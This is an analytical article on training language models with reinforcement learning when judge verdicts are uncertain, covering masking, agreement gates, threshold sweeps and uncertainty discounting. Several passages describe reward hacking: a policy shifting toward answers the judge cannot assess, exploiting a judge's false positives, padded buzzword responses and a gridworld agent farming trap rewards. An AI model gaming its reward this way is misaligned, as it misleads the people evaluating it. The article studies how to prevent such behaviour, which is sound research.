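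The best-known use of masking concerns responses that reach the length limit before giving an answer. By default, the *DAPO* system penalized these responses, even if their reasoning was sound up to that point. Masking them raised the system's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 36. The score comes from repeated tests of one trained model, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which masking helped with short length limits but not with long ones. *DAPO* later added a penalty that increased gradually with excess length, which raised the score from 38 to 41. This penalty was meant to discourage length, whereas a judge's uncertainty may have nothing to do with the quality of a response.

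The size of the update also depends on how the code averages the loss. The code in nano-verl's *Recipe*, a guide to an open-source training library, has three options:

- One option averages over all unmasked tokens in the batch. Masking a response shrinks the denominator, so every remaining token counts for more.
- Another adds up each response's token losses and averages over all responses, including masked ones. The remaining responses then gain no extra weight.
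- The last divides each response's loss by its own number of unmasked tokens. For a fully masked response, this means dividing zero by zero, which can corrupt the whole update.

With token averaging, the choice between masking and substitution can matter a lot. If the six confident responses have 500 tokens each and the two uncertain ones have 2,000 each, the denominator is 3,000 tokens with masking but 7,000 with substitution, because tokens with zero advantage still count. The confident responses therefore have about half as much influence with substitution as with masking, even after the 15% increase in their advantages.

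### What can still change a withheld response

A zero advantage removes only the direct effect of the reward. Some setups also penalise the policy for drifting from the reference model (the KL penalty). If this penalty covers every token, a rollout with zero advantage still pulls the policy towards the reference model. Masking the rollout's entire loss removes that pull too. *DAPO* has no KL penalty, and Liu and colleagues set theirs to zero, so neither experiment shows what happens when a KL penalty acts on many withheld rollouts.

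Training can change the probability of a response even when its reward is neutral. All responses share the policy's parameters, so if an uncertain response opens in the same way as an accepted one, the update makes that opening more likely in both. Probabilities must also add up to one, so a large gain for accepted responses leaves less for everything else. Optimisers with momentum, such as AdamW, keep moving the parameters in the direction of recent updates even when the current gradient is zero.

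A response whose reward is withheld also scores higher than a rejected one. In the example, substitution gives rejected responses −1.15 and uncertain ones 0, so a policy that often fails can reduce its penalties by writing answers that the judge cannot assess. Training could therefore gradually shift the policy towards uncertain responses, even though each one is treated neutrally.

### Groups without a gradient

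If only one verdict in a group is kept, or all the kept verdicts give the same reward, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. If none are kept, the mean is undefined and the code needs a special rule.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls groups with a standard deviation of zero "silent". If the judge accepts each response with probability $p$, the probability that all $n$ surviving verdicts agree is $p^n+(1-p)^n$. Withholding lowers $n$, which makes silent groups more common:

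| Surviving verdicts | Silent groups, judge accepts 50% | Silent groups, judge accepts 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 43% |
| 6 | 3% | 53% |
| 4 | 13% | 66% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% |

These figures assume that uncertainty is unrelated to whether the judge would accept the response. On hard prompts, silent groups are common even with full coverage. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned no reward on 45.6% of prompts in MATH, a set of competition problems, and on 82.9% in a harder set. After one pass of training, the figures were still 39.9% and 78.2%. The paper also notes that a KL penalty still acts on silent groups. If most of a batch is silent, the policy may drift back towards the reference model and lose some of what it has learned.

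One solution is to drop silent groups and replace them. The *DAPO* system does this with *dynamic sampling*, which generates responses to new prompts until the batch contains only groups with both right and wrong answers. Dynamic sampling was the last change added to the system and produced the largest gain, raising the AIME score from 42 to 50. In a separate comparison on a baseline setup, training reached the same performance faster with dynamic sampling than without it. Dropping a silent group loses no reward signal, because the group had none. But dropping every prompt that has any uncertain response would also discard the example group above, including its three acceptances and three rejections.

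The policy still has to generate the responses that training discards. If 82.9% of groups gave no training signal, filling a batch would take almost six times as many prompts. *DAPO* argues that this need not slow training much, because a few very long responses often determine how long a batch takes. The example settings in NVIDIA's guide stop sampling after 10 batches.

Dynamic sampling also changes which prompts the policy learns from. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises it for favouring prompts of medium difficulty, since a small group of responses to a hard prompt seldom includes a success. It instead samples more responses to hard prompts. A developer could do the same for prompts for which most verdicts are discarded as uncertain, though this would require more judge calls and might still produce mostly uncertain verdicts.

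*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that on prompts the policy solves less than half the time, dynamic sampling multiplies the average advantage of wrong responses by a larger factor than that of right ones. For a prompt with a 10% success rate and groups of eight, the factors are 1.92 for wrong responses and 1.00 for right ones. The paper concludes that the policy mostly learns to avoid the wrong answers it has seen. But the result concerns the average response of each kind. Within each group, the advantages add up to zero with or without dynamic sampling, so penalties do not outweigh rewards.

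Scoring uncertain responses 0 can also make the filter keep groups it should drop. If a group has six accepted responses scored 1 and two uncertain responses scored 0, the standard deviation is above zero, so the group stays in the batch even though it contains no comparison the judge is sure about. With group-mean substitution, all eight rewards are 1 and the filter drops the group.

### Ties and 0.5 labels in pairwise training

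Some methods compare responses two at a time. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate each response's advantage as the average of its reward differences from the others in the group. Their judge can choose either response or call a tie. They convert a tie into a preference probability of 0.5, which gives a reward difference of zero.

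A tie adds zero to the sum of a response's comparisons, but its other comparisons can still give it a nonzero advantage. Suppose response A beats B and D by 3 each, which corresponds to a preference probability of about 95%, and ties with C. A's advantage is (3 + 3 + 0)/3 = 2. If the procedure discards the tied pair, A's advantage is (3 + 3)/2 = 3. The tie lowers the advantage because it counts as evidence that A and C are equally good, whereas discarding the pair leaves their difference unknown. In both cases, C's advantage depends on its comparisons with B and D.

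The distinction between labelling a pair 0.5 and discarding it matters more when a developer uses the pairs to train a reward model. A label of 0.5 pulls the two scores together. If the model currently scores one response 2 points above the other, it predicts an 88% chance that the higher-scored response is preferred. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is then 0.88 − 0.5 = 0.38, so training narrows the gap. Discarding the pair gives a slope of zero. A label of 0.5 is therefore suitable when there is good reason to think the two responses are equally good, and discarding is suitable when the judge cannot determine how they compare.

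Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. It calculates the reward gap between two responses by comparing their relative probabilities under the policy with those under the reference model. At the start of training there is no gap, so a neutral label of 0.5 has no effect. Once the policy has changed, the same label pulls it back towards the reference model.

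### Agreement gates

An *agreement gate* rewards a response only if two judges both accept it. Suppose each judge accepts 20% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of right ones, and their errors are independent. The gate then accepts 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of wrong responses and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of right ones. The false-positive rate falls from 20% to 4%, but the false-negative rate rises from 10% to 19%. $J$, the acceptance rate for right responses minus the rate for wrong ones, rises from 0.70 to 0.77.

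The gate does not always help. If $t$ is the share of right responses that each judge accepts and $f$ is the share of wrong ones, then

$$J_{\text{gate}} = t^2 - f^2 = (t-f)(t+f) = J\,(t+f)$$

The last factor exceeds 1 only if the judges' false-positive rate is higher than their false-negative rate. If the two rates were swapped, the gate would lower $J$ from 0.70 to 0.63.

A gate treats disagreement as rejection, so the two uncertain responses in the group of eight get the same −0.77 as they would from a plain zero reward. A neutral alternative is to withhold the verdict unless the judges agree. The table compares the options for the same two judges, assuming that half of all responses are right. The last row uses the earlier ratio for progress per update.

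| | One judge | Agreement gate | Withhold on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives among verdicts used | 20% | 4% | 5.9% |
| False negatives among verdicts used | 10% | 19% | 1.2% |
| $J$ | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Coverage | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Progress per update | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Withholding performs better in this comparison, but the comparison treats all errors as random. If the policy can exploit one judge's false positives, the gate has an advantage because it penalises those responses when the other judge rejects them.

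Both options depend on the judges making different mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the gate's false-positive rate is 12% instead of 4%, and $J$ is about 0.74. One judge can also be consistently more lenient than the other. In four of Liu and colleagues' two-judge runs, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.61% of the rollouts with strong disagreement. A gate built from such a pair would mostly reproduce the stricter judge's verdicts.

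The only evidence on agreement gates in training is small-scale. *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, a 2026 Stanford student project by Budianu and Bejar, combined a language-model judge with an exact checker whose verdicts were flipped at random. The task was to reach a target number by arithmetic. The project used MaxRL, a training method that gives rare successes extra weight. If only one response in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is 15, so a single false positive on a hard prompt can do a lot of damage.

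One study applied the gating method to recorded responses and measured how much of the update would reinforce wrong answers. With 10% of the checker's verdicts flipped, the share was 30.8% without a gate. A gate using a simulated judge with a 10% error rate reduced it to 4.0%, and one using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which accepted about 25% of wrong answers, reduced it to 12.4%. In a toy problem with no language model, the gate raised accuracy from 0.455 to 0.591 when 10% of verdicts were flipped. When the checker made no errors, the gate lowered accuracy from 0.665 to 0.641 because it rejected some right answers.

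Budianu and Bejar did not train a language model with the gate. Because they flipped the checker's verdicts at random, its errors were independent of the real judge's, which is the most favourable case for the gate. Two language models judging the same essay would probably share more of their mistakes.

The project trained a small language model with a filter that dropped suspicious verdicts. Within each group, the filter removed the accepted response that was least likely under the policy and the rejected response that was most likely. The model trained with the filter succeeded on the first attempt 47.0% of the time, compared with 41.9% in an otherwise similar run without the filter, but its success rate within 32 attempts was lower, at 70% compared with 76%. Budianu and Bejar think the filter discarded unusual but correct responses. Each figure comes from one run, so the size of the trade-off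 is uncertain.

### Confirming that the advantage is zero

Before paying for a training run, a developer can check most of this in a few minutes by putting made-up rewards through all the scaling and normalisation steps and inspecting the advantage that enters the loss.

1. **Run an unbalanced group.** Use five acceptances, one rejection and two withheld responses. The withheld ones should have an advantage of zero, apart from rounding. A balanced group is a poor test, because a fixed reward of 0.5 would pass it by luck.
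2. **Add an easier prompt to the batch.** The withheld advantages should stay at zero. They may not if the code subtracts the batch mean, as in the GRPO settings that Zeng, Fu and colleagues, in *PPO, GRPO, and Related Algorithms*, list for the AReaL training library. If the group mean is 0.5 and the batch mean is 0.3, a substituted reward ends up 0.2 above the baseline.
3. **Trace a missing reward.** In Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, a reward function can return "None" to exclude itself from a sample's total. If the judge is the only reward function, nothing is left to add up, and an empty sum is normally 0. If there is also a formatting reward, the withheld response may end up with the same total as a rejected one.
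4. **Substitute last.** Length penalties, formatting bonuses and changes of scale can move a reward away from the group mean if the code applies them after the substitution. AReaL also subtracts its KL penalty from the rewards before it computes advantages, so this check needs a KL coefficient of zero.
5. **Try the extreme cases.** Test groups with no surviving verdicts, one survivor and several identical survivors. Every advantage should be zero, and none should be undefined. A small constant in the denominator stops rounding errors from turning into large advantages.
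6. **Test the filter on a fully withheld group.** Zeng and colleagues give an example filter that keeps any group with a mean reward between 0 and 1. If the code sets all eight rewards to 0.5, the group passes but teaches nothing. A filter based on the standard deviation after substitution would catch it.
7. **Measure the gradient.** Compute the loss on the withheld responses alone, with the KL penalty and any other extra terms switched off. The gradient should be zero. Switching the terms back on one at a time shows how much each one still moves the policy.

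## Choosing how much to withhold

A threshold on the judge's uncertainty determines how many verdicts training ignores. A threshold that is too permissive lets misleading verdicts reach the policy, while one that is too strict leaves the policy little to learn from. Liu and colleagues tested several thresholds for their method, RaRE (Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles), which uses the group mean when two judges disagree about a rollout.

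### Withholding when two judges disagree

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, for 100 steps. Each step used eight prompts with eight rollouts each, so a run had 6,400 rollouts. They tested the medical policies on 3,931 English prompts from HealthBench, a set of health questions with grading rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The untrained model scored 0.257. Training with a single judge raised the score to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge.

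| Source of the reward | Every verdict used | Strong disagreements withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, plain average | 0.307 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 | 0.364 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as a check | 0.339 | 0.342 |

The threshold was 0.30 throughout, and in the first row it removed about 5% of rollouts. In the second row, each judge's rating is weighted by 1/(1 + variance), where the variance comes from the judge's probabilities over the ratings. A certain judge gets a weight of 1, and one split evenly between ratings of 1 and 5 gets 0.2.

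Both pairs did worse than their better judge alone without withholding but beat the best single judge with it, although the first pair's lead of 0.8 points is within the margin of error. The last row is the clearest test of withholding, because the reward comes from one judge and the second judge only decides which rollouts to ignore. The gain there was 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Withholding may therefore have mostly repaired harm from combining two judges' ratings, such as averaging a 1 and a 5 into a 3 that reflects neither judge's opinion.

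Withholding rewards did not always repair that harm. When Liu and colleagues used plain ratings from DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini instead of weighted ones, the policy scored 0.295, even though they withheld rewards when the judges strongly disagreed. With either judge alone, it scored about 0.34.

The gain in the first row is also surprisingly large for such a small change. By the earlier measure of progress per update, removing 5% of verdicts increases progress by about 5% if they are pure noise, and by about 17% if they are all wrong. The improvement over the untrained model grew by 80%, from 5.0 points to 9.0. The removed verdicts may have contained errors that the policy would have learned to exploit, or one of the two runs may have been unusually good or bad. Liu and colleagues report repeated training runs only for science, so the medical results are not enough to tell which explanation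 is right.

GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the grader, so the researchers had GLM-5.3-Flash, from a different model family, grade the same answers again. The weighted pair with withholding still came first, at 0.355, and DeepSeek alone was second, at 0.332. The plain pair with withholding fell below it, to 0.322. The second grading did not include the pairs without withholding, so it supports the full RaRE method but does not isolate the effect of withholding.

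### The threshold sweeps

To choose among several thresholds, Liu and colleagues trained a policy at each one with the Gemini and DeepSeek pair and tested each policy on 1,000 HealthBench prompts.

| Threshold | Rollouts withheld | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.314 | 0.295 to 0.335 |
| 0.35 | 2% | 0.273 | 0.254 to 0.294 |
| 0.30 | 5% | 0.330 | 0.312 to 0.351 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 0.301 | 0.281 to 0.323 |
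| 0.15 | 14% | 0.251 | 0.233 to 0.271 |

The researchers conclude that 0.15 removes too much of the training signal and 0.35 leaves in too many disagreements. But leaving in disagreements cannot explain why withholding 2% of rollouts scored 4.1 points below withholding none. If disagreements were the problem, the score at 2% should fall between the scores at 0% and 5%.

The intervals don't resolve this, because they come from resampling the test prompts. They show how much a score might change with different prompts, but not with retraining of the same policy. Variation between training runs could produce a jagged curve like this one, and it would also inflate the best setting's score. If five settings were equally good and their scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of the five scores would be 2.3 points too high on average. The best setting here beat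 no withholding by 1.6 points.

Answer length may also have affected the curve, because this test cut answers off at 1,024 tokens and some settings in the sweep may have produced longer answers than others. A policy trained with another judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.322 in the main test but 0.208 in this one, because 97% of its answers reached the limit.

A second medical sweep used the weighted pair. The score was 0.331 without withholding, 0.337 at a threshold of 0.35, 0.365 at 0.30 and 0.235 at 0.25. The 0.30 threshold scored highest for both pairs, which is some evidence for it. The chosen policy also scored 0.362 on prompts that had played no part in the choice, so its result is unlikely to be due to luck with the test prompts. But this check used the same trained policy, so it doesn't test for luck in training. If the 13-point drop between 0.30 and 0.25 is real, a slightly wrong threshold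 can lower the score by far more than the right one raises it.

The science test was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Liu and colleagues used half the questions to choose a threshold and trained the weighted pair's policy five times at each setting.

| Threshold | Rollouts withheld | Score on the validation half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.349 |
| 0.50 | 12% | 0.374 |
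| 0.45 | 25% | 0.356 |
| 0.40 | 24% | 0.380 |
| 0.30 | 29% | 0.362 |

Every threshold beat no withholding, which is more encouraging than the medical curve. The best threshold is less certain, because 0.45 and 0.40 withheld almost the same share of rollouts but their scores differ by 2.4 points. Gaps of that size may be noise.

On the other half of the questions, withholding at 0.40 raised the pair's score from 0.372 to 0.412, compared with 0.406 for the best single judge. The pair's lead of 0.6 points is less than one question out of 99 and is not statistically significant over the five runs.

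The sweeps also show that the same threshold can withhold different shares of rollouts in different setups. A threshold of 0.30 withheld 5% of rollouts for one pair in medicine and 29% for another pair in science. Coverage is therefore easier to compare across judges and tasks than the threshold.

### Faster learning or a better final policy

All of these runs used the same number of rollouts, and withholding did not reduce the compute needed to generate or judge them. The results therefore compare the quality of policies after the same amount of experience. A higher score could mean that the policy learned faster, that it would end up better however long training lasted, or both. Longer runs could distinguish these possibilities, but Liu and colleagues stopped at 100 steps.

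RaRE also needs a second judge. Judge calls for one run cost $4.46, including $0.99 for GPT-4o-mini, and the median time to score a batch rose from 1.01 to 2.06 seconds. The policy may therefore learn less per dollar even if it learns more from each rollout.

A study of a different kind of selection shows why run length matters. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that picks prompts the policy is likely to get right about half the time. The filter matched the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO with 78% of the generated tokens. In a longer experiment with Qwen3-0.6B, it led by 1.9 points at the original token budget but by only 0.5 at twice that budget (interval −0.5 to 1.6), so most of its advantage was faster early progress. Doubling the learning rate of ordinary GRPO gave that model about the same gain as the filter.

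### Different thresholds for acceptances and rejections

RaRE applies one threshold to every rollout, but a wrong acceptance often harms training more than a wrong rejection because the policy can learn to produce more of what the judge wrongly accepts. If a correct verdict has a value of 1 for training and a wrong one has a value of $-\lambda$, a verdict is worth using only if its chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, the same rule given earlier for a policy that can answer "I don't know". If $\lambda$ is 3 for acceptances and 1 for rejections, an acceptance should be more than 75% likely to be right and a rejection more than 50%.

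The probability of being right also depends on how often the policy succeeds. Take a judge with false-positive and false-negative rates of 10%:

| Policy's success rate | Acceptances that are right | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 97% |
| 60% | 93% | 86% |

On hard prompts, most responses are wrong, so even a small false-positive rate puts many wrong answers among the accepted ones. On average, accepted answers fall short of the 75% requirement when the policy succeeds 20% of the time, but easily meet it when the policy succeeds 60% of the time. A developer could therefore relax the acceptance threshold as the policy improves, unless the policy has also learned to trigger false positives. The relative harm from false positives and false negatives can also change. In the arithmetic experiments described earlier, for example, random false negatives did more damage than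 random false positives to a model that was already highly accurate.

Using different thresholds for withholding acceptances and rejections can unbalance a group. Suppose a judge accepts four responses and rejects four, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. If the code masks three of the acceptances after computing these advantages, one +1 and four −1s remain. They add up to −3, so the update mostly lowers the probability of responses the policy has just produced, with little indication of what should replace them. Recomputing the advantages from the five remaining verdicts gives one +2 and four −0.5s, which add up to zero.

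The method in *GRPODropout* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) removes some of the above-average responses to which the policy already assigns high probability, in order to keep its outputs varied. Qwen3-4B averaged 63.0 across ten benchmarks with ordinary GRPO. Removing the responses without adjusting the other advantages lowered the average to 16.0, while removing them and recentring the remaining advantages raised it to 65.9.

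### Learning only from rejections

A developer who distrusts acceptances completely can withhold the reward from all of them. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, do this for checks that find errors more reliably than they confirm correct answers. For example, a program that fails a test is wrong, but one that passes a few public tests may still have bugs. They measured the errors of several checks on answers from Qwen3-4B before training:

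| Task | Check | Acceptances that are wrong | Rejections that are right | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Public tests | 20.7% | 100% | 91.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | Public tests | 24.0% | 100% | 89.2% |
| TACO | Public tests | 64.5% | 100% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic puzzles | Constraint checks | 73.0% | 100% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench mathematics | Language model checking its own answers | 46.3% | 95.8% | 12.5% |

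The last row is the only one with an AI judge. Its rejections are nearly always right, but it accepts seven out of eight wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 87.5%. The figures also imply a false-negative rate of about 0.5%, so $J$ is only 0.12. The judge would reject about 6% of answers at these rates, so using only its rejections leaves very little feedback.

Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) makes rejected responses less likely and gives accepted ones no direct update. It has two safeguards against pushing the policy in arbitrary directions. It weakens the push against a response as that response's probability falls below its level in the reference model, and it multiplies each group's loss by the share of responses that were accepted. If 4 of 16 were accepted, the weight is 0.25, and if none were, the group has no effect.

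Averaged across the five tasks, Qwen3-4B solved 46.9% of problems at least once in 16 attempts before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after NOPO. Qwen3-8B solved 48.3% after GRPO and 52.1% after NOPO. The gains came mainly from code and logic. On the task with an AI judge, NOPO scored 0.9 points higher than GRPO with the smaller model and 0.5 points lower with the larger one.

The ranking also depends on how many attempts the policy gets. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on CodeContests:

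| Attempts per problem | Untrained | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.04% | 37.23% | 26.87% |
| 4 | 33.51% | 40.74% | 40.58% |
| 16 | 41.18% | 43.75% | 50.47% |
| 512 | 51.05% | 48.54% | 66.95% |

Ordinary GRPO was better by more than 10 points when only one answer was wanted, even though about a fifth of the acceptances it learned from were wrong at the start of training. NOPO was better when the policy could try many times and something else could pick out a correct answer. Rewarding accepted responses seems to concentrate the policy on a few solutions, which makes its first attempt more likely to be right but reduces the variety of its attempts.

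NOPO withholds rewards based on the type of verdict, regardless of how confident the judge is. A less drastic version would keep the acceptances the judge is most confident about. Xu and colleagues suggest filtering acceptances by uncertainty as future work.

### Guaranteeing a low error rate

Instead of choosing the threshold with the best test score, a developer could set a maximum error rate for the verdicts used. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Audit-First VAPO*, do this with a system that uses a verdict, asks a second judge about it or withholds the update. From a fixed list of candidate rules, it picks the one with the highest guaranteed coverage among those that satisfy

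$$\hat H - \rho\,\hat C + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(3m/\delta)}{2n}} \le 0$$

$\hat C$ is coverage in a labelled sample, $\hat H$ is the share of that sample that is both used and wrong, and $\rho$ is the maximum error rate. The square-root term is a safety margin that accounts for $m$ candidate rules, $n$ labelled verdicts and an allowed failure probability of $\delta$. If no rule qualifies, the system withholds everything.

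The margin means that this takes many labels. With ten candidate rules, 95% confidence, a maximum error rate of 8% and a coverage of 41%, the sample would need about 3,000 labels even if none of the verdicts used were wrong. If 7% were wrong, as in the study's main result, it would need about 180,000. Other statistical bounds can be tighter, but confirming that a 7% error rate is below the 8% limit still takes thousands of labels. The guarantee also stops applying when the policy changes, and it limits the share of wrong verdicts without ensuring a better policy.

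The evidence that selective withholding improves training is weak. Hu and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-0.8B reached 73.8% on grade-school mathematics with selected updates, compared with 70.1% when the same share was withheld at random. But their main table lists the new method at 74.1% accuracy and 41.25% coverage, while an appendix table lists the same figures for an older method that scores 73.3% in the main table. Until someone explains this discrepancy or repeats the experiment, the reported gain is not a reliable guide to what withholding updates can achieve.

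### A procedure for setting the threshold

The weaknesses of these studies suggest how to run a better test:

1. **Fix the budget.** Give every setting the same number of generated tokens, and record training time and judge calls. Count the responses that training throws away. When Singh and colleagues did this, DAPO's dynamic sampling lost 1.8 points against ordinary GRPO, because the discarded groups had used up part of the budget.

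2. **Sweep coverage.** Try 100%, 95%, 90%, 75% and 50%, for example, and use a pilot run to find the threshold for each. Record the coverage separately for acceptances and rejections, since both can drift as the policy changes. If false positives seem more costly, add a setting that withholds only uncertain acceptances.

3. **Withhold at random as a control.** For each coverage level, train another policy that ignores the same number of randomly chosen rollouts. Match the shares of acceptances and rejections too, because removing mostly one kind can change training by itself. GRPODropout shows why this control matters. It removed about 12% of rollouts without considering the judge's uncertainty, and average scores still rose by 1.55 points. Liu and colleagues had no random control, so their results cannot show how much of RaRE's gain depends on which rollouts it removed.

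4. **Tune the baseline.** Try several learning rates with always-on feedback as well as with withholding. Otherwise the withholding run may win only because the baseline was learning too slowly.

5. **Repeat training with several seeds.** Use the same seeds and prompts for every setting and compare the scores in pairs. In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, 24 pairs gave a 95% interval of about 0.7 points either way. With the same variation between runs, five pairs would give about 2 points either way and three pairs about 4. A small study can therefore rule out bad thresholds but cannot separate good ones.

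6. **Confirm the winner.** Train the best setting, its random control and the baseline again with new seeds. Score them on new prompts with a program, human experts or a model from a different family than the training judges. Apply the same length limit that users will have.

7. **Keep training past the budget.** Plot independent test scores throughout the run and continue to at least twice the original budget. If the baseline catches up, withholding improved sample efficiency. If a gap remains after both curves level off, it probably improved the final policy.

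Suppose always-on feedback scores 34.0, random withholding 35.1 and uncertainty-based withholding 35.3, each give or take 0.5 points. Withholding helped, but using the judge's uncertainty to decide what to withhold added little or nothing, so the team could skip measuring it. If random withholding scored 33.6 instead, the improvement would come from using the judge's uncertainty.

The full procedure is practical for a small model. Five coverage levels, with a random control for each level below 100%, make nine configurations, or 45 runs with five seeds each. If each run used the same resources as a RaRE run, which takes eight GPUs about an hour, the sweep would need 360 GPU-hours and about $200 in judge calls. Confirming three configurations with 24 new seeds each would add 576 GPU-hours. For a large model, a team might have to run the sweep on a smaller one and then test only two or three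 coverage levels at full size, since the best threshold may differ between the two models.

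## Discounting, penalising or asking a stronger judge instead

Withholding means either using a verdict in full or discarding it. A developer could instead *discount* a doubtful verdict by giving it less weight, *penalise* the response because the judge is unsure of it, or *escalate* the case to a more reliable judge.

Suppose a judge evaluates the same response five times and accepts it four times. If an acceptance counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, the estimated reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Suppose also that the group's mean reward is 0.5.

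| Option | Reward used | Difference from the group mean |
|---|---|---|
| Use the verdict as it is | 0.80 | +0.30 |
| Withhold | 0.50 | 0 |
| Discount by half | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| Penalise (with β = 0.2, explained below) | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Escalate | 1 or 0 | +0.50 or −0.50 |

(The table holds the group mean fixed and leaves out the division by the standard deviation.)

Discounting still reinforces the response, only less, while a strong enough penalty makes the policy less likely to produce it. Asking a stronger judge gives a full-strength verdict for or against the response. If the response has an 80% chance of being right, a perfect second judge would give +0.50 four times out of five and −0.50 once, which averages +0.30. Using the original verdict unchanged gives the same average, but the perfect judge would reinforce only the correct responses.

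### Discounting in proportion to doubt

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose a method called UARM that shrinks GRPO advantages when a reward model is unsure. It works as follows:

1. Train the reward model to predict several quantiles of the reward instead of one number. The median serves as the reward.
2. Use held-out labelled data to find how many neighbouring quantile intervals the model must join to cover the true reward 90% of the time. This is a conformal method, and the resulting range is wider for responses that the model finds hard to score.
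3. Convert the width of the range into a noise variance for each response.
4. Subtract the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards. What remains estimates how much the responses truly differ.
5. Multiply each advantage by a reliability weight:

$$w_i = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise},i}}$$

If the true rewards in the example group have a standard deviation of 0.4, the same as the noise, the weight is 0.5, as in the table. UARM would give a lower weight of 0.2, because it divides the full width of the range by 1.645, which for a normal distribution gives twice the standard deviation of the noise.

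Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A helpful response scores 8, and a long, padded one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20. The group mean is 9, so the helpful response gets an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66. UARM gives the padded response a weight near zero, which removes most of its reward for padding. But the method still subtracts the original mean of 9, and the other three responses all score below that, so the update makes the helpful response less likely. Withholding the padded response's score and recomputing the mean would lower the mean to about 5.3 and give the helpful response a positive advantage.

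The paper's abstract reports less reward hacking and better policies, but the experiments measure only how well the reward model predicts scores. In one dataset, UARM's predictions explained 54% of the variation in helpfulness ratings on the half of the test responses it was most confident about, compared with 53% for the best competing method and 36% for a model tested on a random half. On two other datasets, UARM reached 79% and 99%, against 77% and 96% for the best competitors. These results support the uncertainty estimate, but Pan and colleagues leave testing how the weights affect a policy to future work.

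Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, does train policies, though in small simulated worlds. The method scores each action by dividing its estimated value $\mu$ by a term that grows with two kinds of disagreement:

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)}$$

Here $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among five value estimates, $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among three simulated annotators, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the discount. In the main test, a player on a grid could walk to a goal worth 10 points or keep stepping on trap squares that gave 4 points but harmed the true objective. On a 10-by-10 grid, discounting cut trap visits over the last 100 episodes by 93.6%, from 4,290 to 274. Three established methods for cautious or constrained learning did not reduce trap visits.

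The average observed reward also fell, from 165.87 to 1.23. Much of that drop is desirable because the traps supplied most of the reward. But the remaining 274 visits alone would be worth about 11 points per episode, so the policy seems almost never to have reached the goal. In a separate comparison, the true return rose from −19.8 to −4.0. Singha reports that the gap between observed and true return shrank to 3.2, but the averages given, 9.1 and −4.0, are 13.1 apart.

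The set-up favoured discounting because one of the three annotators was designed to give erratic rewards at the traps, so the uncertainty coincided with the exploitable errors. Still, an ablation suggests that the discount itself reduced trap visits. The baseline averaged 16.2 visits per episode, and estimating both kinds of uncertainty without using them gave 13.5. Discounting by uncertainty in the value estimates alone reduced this to 4, and discounting by both kinds reduced it to almost none.

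Singha's formula pulls values towards zero, which would not be neutral in GRPO. With a total uncertainty of 0.4 and $\lambda = 1$, the example's reward of 0.8 becomes 0.57, still above the group mean. With $\lambda = 2$ it becomes 0.44, which is below the mean and so acts as a penalty. At the same settings, a reward of −0.8 rises to −0.44, so uncertainty makes a bad response look better. To avoid both effects, a developer can shrink the advantage, or pull the reward towards the group mean instead of zero.

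### Soft weights and hard filters

Some evidence that partial trust can beat a strict cut-off comes from training without an answer key. In test-time reinforcement learning, the policy answers a question many times, and every response that matches the most common answer earns a reward. This method fails when the most common answer is wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study it was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions.

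*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds a second model that turns each response's reasoning into a short Python program and runs it. If the program's output matches the response's answer, the response counts as verified and gets $\omega$ votes instead of one. Training then rewards every response whose answer wins the weighted vote.

They tested five models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on three mathematics benchmarks. The weighted vote beat the plain majority vote in all 15 pairings of model and benchmark, and the average gain for each model was between 1.5 and 2.9 points. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. Many of the gains are smaller than the variation between runs, but 15 gains out of 15 would rarely happen by chance.

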